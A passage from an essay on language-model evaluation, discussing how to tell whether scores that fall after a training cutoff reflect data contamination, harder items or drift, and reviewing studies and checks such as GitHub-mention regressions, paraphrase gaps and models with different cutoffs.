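A tester who wants to follow scores over time can also fix the weight of each topic. If a model's loss is 0.70 on news and 0.60 on shop pages, and the share of shop pages rises from 50% to 60%, the average loss falls from 0.65 to 0.64 even though the model hasn't changed. Holding the weights at 50% removes that fall. But fixed weights can't correct for changes within a topic, such as when an election dominates the news for a year.

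Reporting results by source is more informative because it shows where a difference comes from. It would have made the opposite trends on BBC news and arXiv immediately visible. Ivanov found similar results on web text, code and miscellaneous material, which is reassuring, but a later cutoff could improve results on all three.

Testers can also compare scores across months by rescoring a few old models on every new test set and reporting how far each new model is ahead of them. This corrects for differences in difficulty between months, much as Li, Armandpour and colleagues did with their July 2024 model. But the old models get further out of date every month. If being a year older adds a penalty of 0.013 bits per byte, a new model would appear to be further ahead than last year's by that amount, even if it were no more skilful and its data were just as fresh when tested. Testers can reduce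 this error by regularly replacing the old models with newer ones and scoring both groups on the same pages at each changeover.

Whether the advantage of fresh training data should count depends on how the score is used. Lazaridou and colleagues favour tests on future text partly because people use models on text written after training. Someone choosing a model to summarise today's news doesn't need to know whether a low loss comes from skill or from recent data. The difference does matter for a limit on pretraining loss, because a developer could cross the limit just by adding last year's web pages, without having found a better way to train.

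## What a drop in scores after the cutoff shows

Researchers also use the training cutoff to look for contamination in older tests. They score a model on items from before and after its cutoff, and if it does worse on the later ones, they conclude that the earlier ones leaked into its training data and inflated its score. *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* (2023), an early example, reported that GPT-4 did noticeably worse on problems from the programming contest site Codeforces released after September 2021, its cutoff at the time. The paper cited this drop as a reason to doubt how well the model reasons.

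Recent models show such drops too. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), Huang, Mathai and colleagues had AI agents repair Linux crashes. The agents produced the same fix as the developers up to 25% more often for bugs fixed before the model's cutoff. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), models predicted the outcomes of events and were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate when the outcome was known before the cutoff.

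A drop can have more than one cause, which a simple formula makes clear:

drop = (*m*<sub>old</sub> − *m*<sub>new</sub>) + *e*

Here *m*<sub>old</sub> and *m*<sub>new</sub> are the points that contamination adds to the scores on old and new items, and *e* is how much easier the old items are for a model that has seen neither set. Someone who reads a ten-point drop as ten points of contamination assumes that *m*<sub>new</sub> and *e* are both zero. But *e* can be positive even if people find the two sets equally hard, because drift makes newer material harder for a model with older training data.

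The choice of items can easily break this assumption. *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand online discussions, compared Stack Exchange threads from 2008 to 2018 with Hacker News threads from early 2026. Eighteen models showed no consistent advantage on the old threads. But the two sets come from different sites, so easier threads on Hacker News could have cancelled out an effect of contamination. *LongSocialBench* acknowledges that its comparison can't rule out contamination.

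### Controlling for difficulty: Codeforces and Project Euler

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, looked for a sign of contamination that was unlikely to appear just because newer problems were harder. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both with a cutoff of September 2021, on problems from Codeforces (2010 to 2023) and Project Euler (2001 to 2023). The models wrote programs for the Codeforces problems, and the pass rate was the share of a problem's test cases that the program got right. Project Euler is a site of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program, but the models had to give the answer directly.

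For each problem, Roberts and colleagues recorded the site's difficulty rating and counted how often the problem's name or number appeared in public projects on GitHub. A problem with many mentions probably appeared in the training data many times. They fitted a regression that predicts the pass rate from difficulty and GitHub mentions, with separate effects before and after the cutoff. If new problems were just harder, the pass rate would fall, but there would be no obvious reason for GitHub mentions to matter only before the cutoff.

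The table shows the factor by which the odds of passing rise with each unit of the logarithm of GitHub mentions, at equal difficulty. A factor of 1 means no association.

| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, Codeforces | 1.045 | 1.000 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Codeforces | 1.025 | 1.014 |
| GPT-4, Project Euler | 1.478 | No problems solved |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Project Euler | 1.277 (not significant) | No problems solved |

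*To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* (2024), the slides for a conference talk on this work, gives three criteria for concluding that a model is contaminated. More GitHub mentions must go with a higher pass rate before the cutoff, there must be no such association after it, and the difference between the two should be statistically significant. GPT-4 clearly meets all three on Codeforces. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the associations before and after the cutoff are too similar, and the slides list only GPT-4 as probably contaminated.

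The intervals around the Codeforces figures are probably too narrow, because the regression counts every test case as a separate trial, but a program tends to pass or fail many of a problem's test cases together. Some problems have more than 500 test cases. GPT-4's factors were almost the same (1.044 and 0.998) when the researchers used only the public test cases that come with each problem, which eases this concern somewhat.

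The Project Euler result is convincing because most of these puzzles are very hard to answer without running a program. As the slides point out, any correct answers therefore suggest that the models remembered them. The models solved none of the 72 problems from after the cutoff.

Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that the problems changed in other ways and that they can't rule out hidden causes. For example, the median input in Codeforces' public test cases grew from 18 characters before the cutoff to 38 after it. So both contamination and harder problems probably lowered GPT-4's scores on new problems. The pattern in GitHub mentions is good evidence that contamination contributed to the drop, but it doesn't show how much.

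### Test of Time: no drop over 26 months

In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) tested more models, all newer, and found no general drop in scores. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted on arXiv from May 2023 to June 2025 and used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn theorems from them into questions that take several steps to solve. They kept 1,643 questions after checks and gave them to eight models with cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025.

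Accuracy was higher after the cutoff in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and subject. It rose by an average of 2.19 points, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 3.78. That interval treats the 16 results as independent, but all eight models answered the same questions, so a run of easy questions in 2025 would have raised all their scores. Zhang and colleagues call the rise a puzzle and suggest that arXiv may now contain more papers with trivial results. If so, *e* is negative, and easier new questions could be hiding a small effect of contamination.

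Their main explanation for the missing drop is that o4-mini changed the material so much that the models no longer recognised it. To test this, they made fill-in-the-blank questions from the same papers by removing five terms from each abstract. This time scores fell after the cutoff, by 0.7 to 2.3 points for three models on 400 of the papers, and by 3.5 to 5.3 points for three other models on papers from an earlier benchmark.

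I don't find the fill-in-the-blank result decisive, because drift could produce it without any contamination, as the arXiv results of Lazaridou and colleagues showed.

Drift is a weaker explanation for the drop on LiveCodeBench. o4-mini rewrote 400 programming problems with known dates, changing names and test values but keeping the method of solution. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on the original problems from after their cutoffs, but showed no clear drop on the rewritten ones. Both versions of a problem are equally new in substance, so the difference must be related to the wording.

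Rewriting had a less consistent effect on multiple-choice questions about dated events from Wikipedia. GPT-4's drop of 1.0 points became a rise of 2.8, but GPT-4o-mini's drop only shrank from 7.6 points to 5.0. A model can't know about events that happened after its training data end, so a drop on such questions isn't evidence that the questions leaked.

If rewriting the questions reduces the benefit of memorization, scores on old questions should fall while scores on new ones stay about the same. A smaller gap alone doesn't show which score changed, so both are worth reporting.

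Zhang and colleagues also used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to a model's answer. They ranked 40 papers known to be in OLMo 2's training data among 10,000 sampled training documents. The source paper came first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the rewritten ones. This fits their explanation, but the fill-in-the-blank questions use sentences from the paper's abstract, and that overlap in wording alone might lead the method to rank the paper first.

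They stress that the training data may be contaminated even if scores don't drop after the cutoff. But a fair score depends less on whether the source papers were in the training data than on whether they helped the model answer. The influence results suggest that the papers helped little with the rewritten questions.

### Whether the comparison could have found a drop

Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) report no sharp change either in *InteractBench*, a test of 322 contest problems in which a program must query a judge to obtain hidden information. For each year, they averaged the success rates of six models over all problems released in that year or later. The averages changed gradually as the starting year moved forward.

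But averaging each year's problems with those from all later years makes a sudden drop look gradual. Suppose there are equally many problems from each year from 2016 to 2025, and a model solves 60% of those up to 2023 and 40% of those after. The average is 56% for problems from 2016 on, 50% from 2022 on, 46.7% from 2023 on and 40% from 2024 on. The largest change from one starting year to the next is 6.7 points, a third of the true 20-point drop. Separate averages for each year would show the drop better, although with 322 problems each year's average would be noisy. The six models are also recent (for example, Gemini 3 Pro's stated cutoff is January 2025), so few of the problems can be newer than their cutoffs.

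These comparisons often use samples that are too small. In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, 14 of 15 models did at least as well on items from after their cutoffs as on earlier ones, but GPT-5.4 had only three later items. Even with 100 items from before the cutoff and 50 from after, if a model gets about half of each right, the standard error of the difference is 8.7 points, so the comparison could easily miss a real drop of ten points.

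Sorting items by difficulty makes the comparison fairer but the groups smaller. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) sorted 40 tasks in which AI agents try to rediscover published findings. On easy tasks, an agent using o4-mini scored 64.6 for findings published before the cutoff and 42.1 for those published after it. On hard tasks, it scored 12.2 and 20.1. Results varied too much within each group for either difference to mean much.

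An interval at least shows how large a drop would be consistent with the data. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 scored 1.6 points higher on earlier periods, with an interval from 5.3 points lower to 8.5 points higher. The paper rightly adds that even this interval doesn't show how large the effect of contamination could be, because the periods also differ in the number of papers and perhaps in difficulty.

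### Comparison with models that cannot know the answer

*Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) measured memory more directly. Economists use language models to forecast the economy from statements by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. A model given a statement from 2021 may have been trained on text about the rise in inflation in 2022, so what looks like forecasting skill may be memory. The researchers call this temporal contamination.

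For each of the 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024, they gave each model only the quarter's name and asked whether the first published figure for US economic growth was above or below 2% a year. The score is the probability that a model ranks a random quarter with growth above 2% higher than a random quarter with growth below 2%, so one might expect a model that doesn't know the answers to score 0.5.

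To check that expectation, they used ChronoGPT, a family of small models that each trained only on text from before a fixed date.

| Model | Score |
| --- | --- |
| ChronoGPT, using for each quarter a version too old to know the answer | 0.48 |
| ChronoGPT with data up to 2011 | 0.64 |
| ChronoGPT with data up to 2024 | 0.64 |
| Seven modern open models | 0.66 to 0.83 |

The 2011 version scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024, which its training data can't have covered. Its guesses presumably followed a pattern that happened to match periods of strong or weak growth. If a modern model got the same score, comparing that score with 0.5 would make the model seem to have memorized something.

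Six of the seven modern models still scored significantly higher than the first version in the table after a correction for multiple comparisons, so they evidently learned from their training data which years had strong growth. Their lead over the 2024 version, which could also have had the outcomes in its training data, was 0.02 to 0.19 and wasn't statistically significant after the correction.

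Arunkumar and colleagues also made the usual before-and-after comparison, using ChronoGPT and a similar family of models with known cutoffs. The results were inconclusive about whether these small models had memorized anything. The difference in scores (before the cutoff minus after) ranged from −0.19 to +0.12, and all five intervals included zero. The 2019 version of ChronoGPT scored higher on the 21 quarters after its cutoff (0.70) than on the 79 before it (0.51). The two groups of quarters come from different economic periods, so they aren't comparable even when the cutoff is exact.

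Their test of actual forecasts also had too little data. The effect of using models that could know the outcome ranged from a 0.9% increase in the error of growth forecasts to a 3.4% reduction. The smallest reduction the test could reliably detect was 8.8% to 13.1%.

A search of OLMo 2's indexed pretraining data for 14-word passages from Federal Reserve documents gave a clearer result. It found passages from 68% of the documents released up to 2021 and from none released in 2023 or later. The most recent matching document was from 2 November 2022, a year before the stated cutoff. A tester who relied on the stated date would count a year of probably unseen documents as seen, which would make any effect of contamination look smaller.

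### Four possible cases

| | Old items leaked | Old items did not leak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Scores drop** | The model remembers old items | New items are harder or need newer knowledge |
| **Scores do not drop** | New items leaked too, new items are easier, or rewriting hides the model's memory | The two sets are equally hard |

New items can still appear in the training data if a model's real cutoff is later than the stated one, as seems to be the case for the two Grok models, or if the new pages contain old text. Random error can also hide a drop or produce one.

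A drop in scores is evidence only that the old items were easier for the model, and its size is a poor measure of how much contamination inflated the old score. If scores do not drop, that is evidence against substantial inflation, provided that the old and new items are equally hard, the model has not seen the new items, and the sample is large enough to detect a drop that would matter.

A tester who only wants a score free of contamination can avoid much of this problem by using the score on the new items. If the model has not seen those items, that score is uncontaminated even if the old one was inflated.

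### Checks that separate memory from difficulty

Comparing models with different cutoffs is one of the best ways to check whether memory explains the drop. If new questions are harder, all models should do worse from the same month on, but if memory is the cause, each should get worse at its own cutoff. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with forecasting questions that had already been settled. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

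| Questions settled | GPT-5.1 (cutoff September 2024) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (cutoff January 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October to December 2024 | 0.204 | 0.136 |
| After both cutoffs | 0.21 | 0.23 |

DeepSeek scored 0.068 better on questions whose outcomes could have been in its training data but not the other model's, and about 0.02 worse on later questions. Its lead on the first set is therefore unlikely to come from better forecasting. DeepSeek's cutoff is less certain than it appears in the table, because the paper gives it as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another. But each model's scores also got sharply worse at about its own cutoff.

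Human results can show whether the questions became harder. On the forecasting site Metaculus, people's early predictions scored almost the same on questions settled before all the models' cutoffs (0.232) as on those settled after (0.243), while the models' average went from 0.11 to 0.24. This check works well for forecasts because people made theirs before the outcome was known. It is less informative about drift, since people can keep up with the news and a fixed model can't.

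For older benchmarks, Xiao and Cheng (2026) recommend comparing a model's scores on the original questions with its scores on paraphrases, in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. Having memorized a question should help mostly with its original wording, while skill should help with both versions. They tested the method on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Compared with a clean model, training on the test raised the gap between originals and paraphrases by 18.7 points on average, while training only on legitimate practice data lowered it by 1.2 points.

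The comparison with a clean model is essential because paraphrasing can make a question harder. On one benchmark, HellaSwag, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases. The method also failed to detect models that had trained on the paraphrases. Xiao and Cheng caught those models only by adding newly written questions.

In one study, contamination hardly affected the ranking of 47 public models, and the rankings on originals and paraphrases had a correlation of 0.997. But in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, the ranking on all 208 questions had a correlation of only 0.532 with the ranking on the 94 clean ones. Chance may explain part of that difference, since 94 questions is a small sample. But models with different cutoffs were also trained on the outcomes of different questions, so contamination helps some much more than others.

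It also helps to choose a measure that is sensitive to memory. Huang and colleagues checked whether a patch stopped the crash and whether it had the same structure and logic as the developer's fix. Programmers can often fix a bug in several ways, so matching the developer's fix more often on bugs from before the cutoff is better evidence of memory than fixing more of those bugs.

Some of these checks don't work for log loss on web pages. Paraphrasing a page changes the text the model has to predict, and there is no human score to compare with. Comparing models with different cutoffs is still useful, as it was for LLaMA and Llama 2, but loss may jump at each model's cutoff because the model lacks knowledge of the period as well as because it hasn't seen the pages. Counting copies, as Roberts and colleagues did with GitHub mentions, could help separate these causes. If remembering pages lowers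 the loss, pages with many copies online should have a lower loss than similar pages that nobody copied before the cutoff, but not after it.
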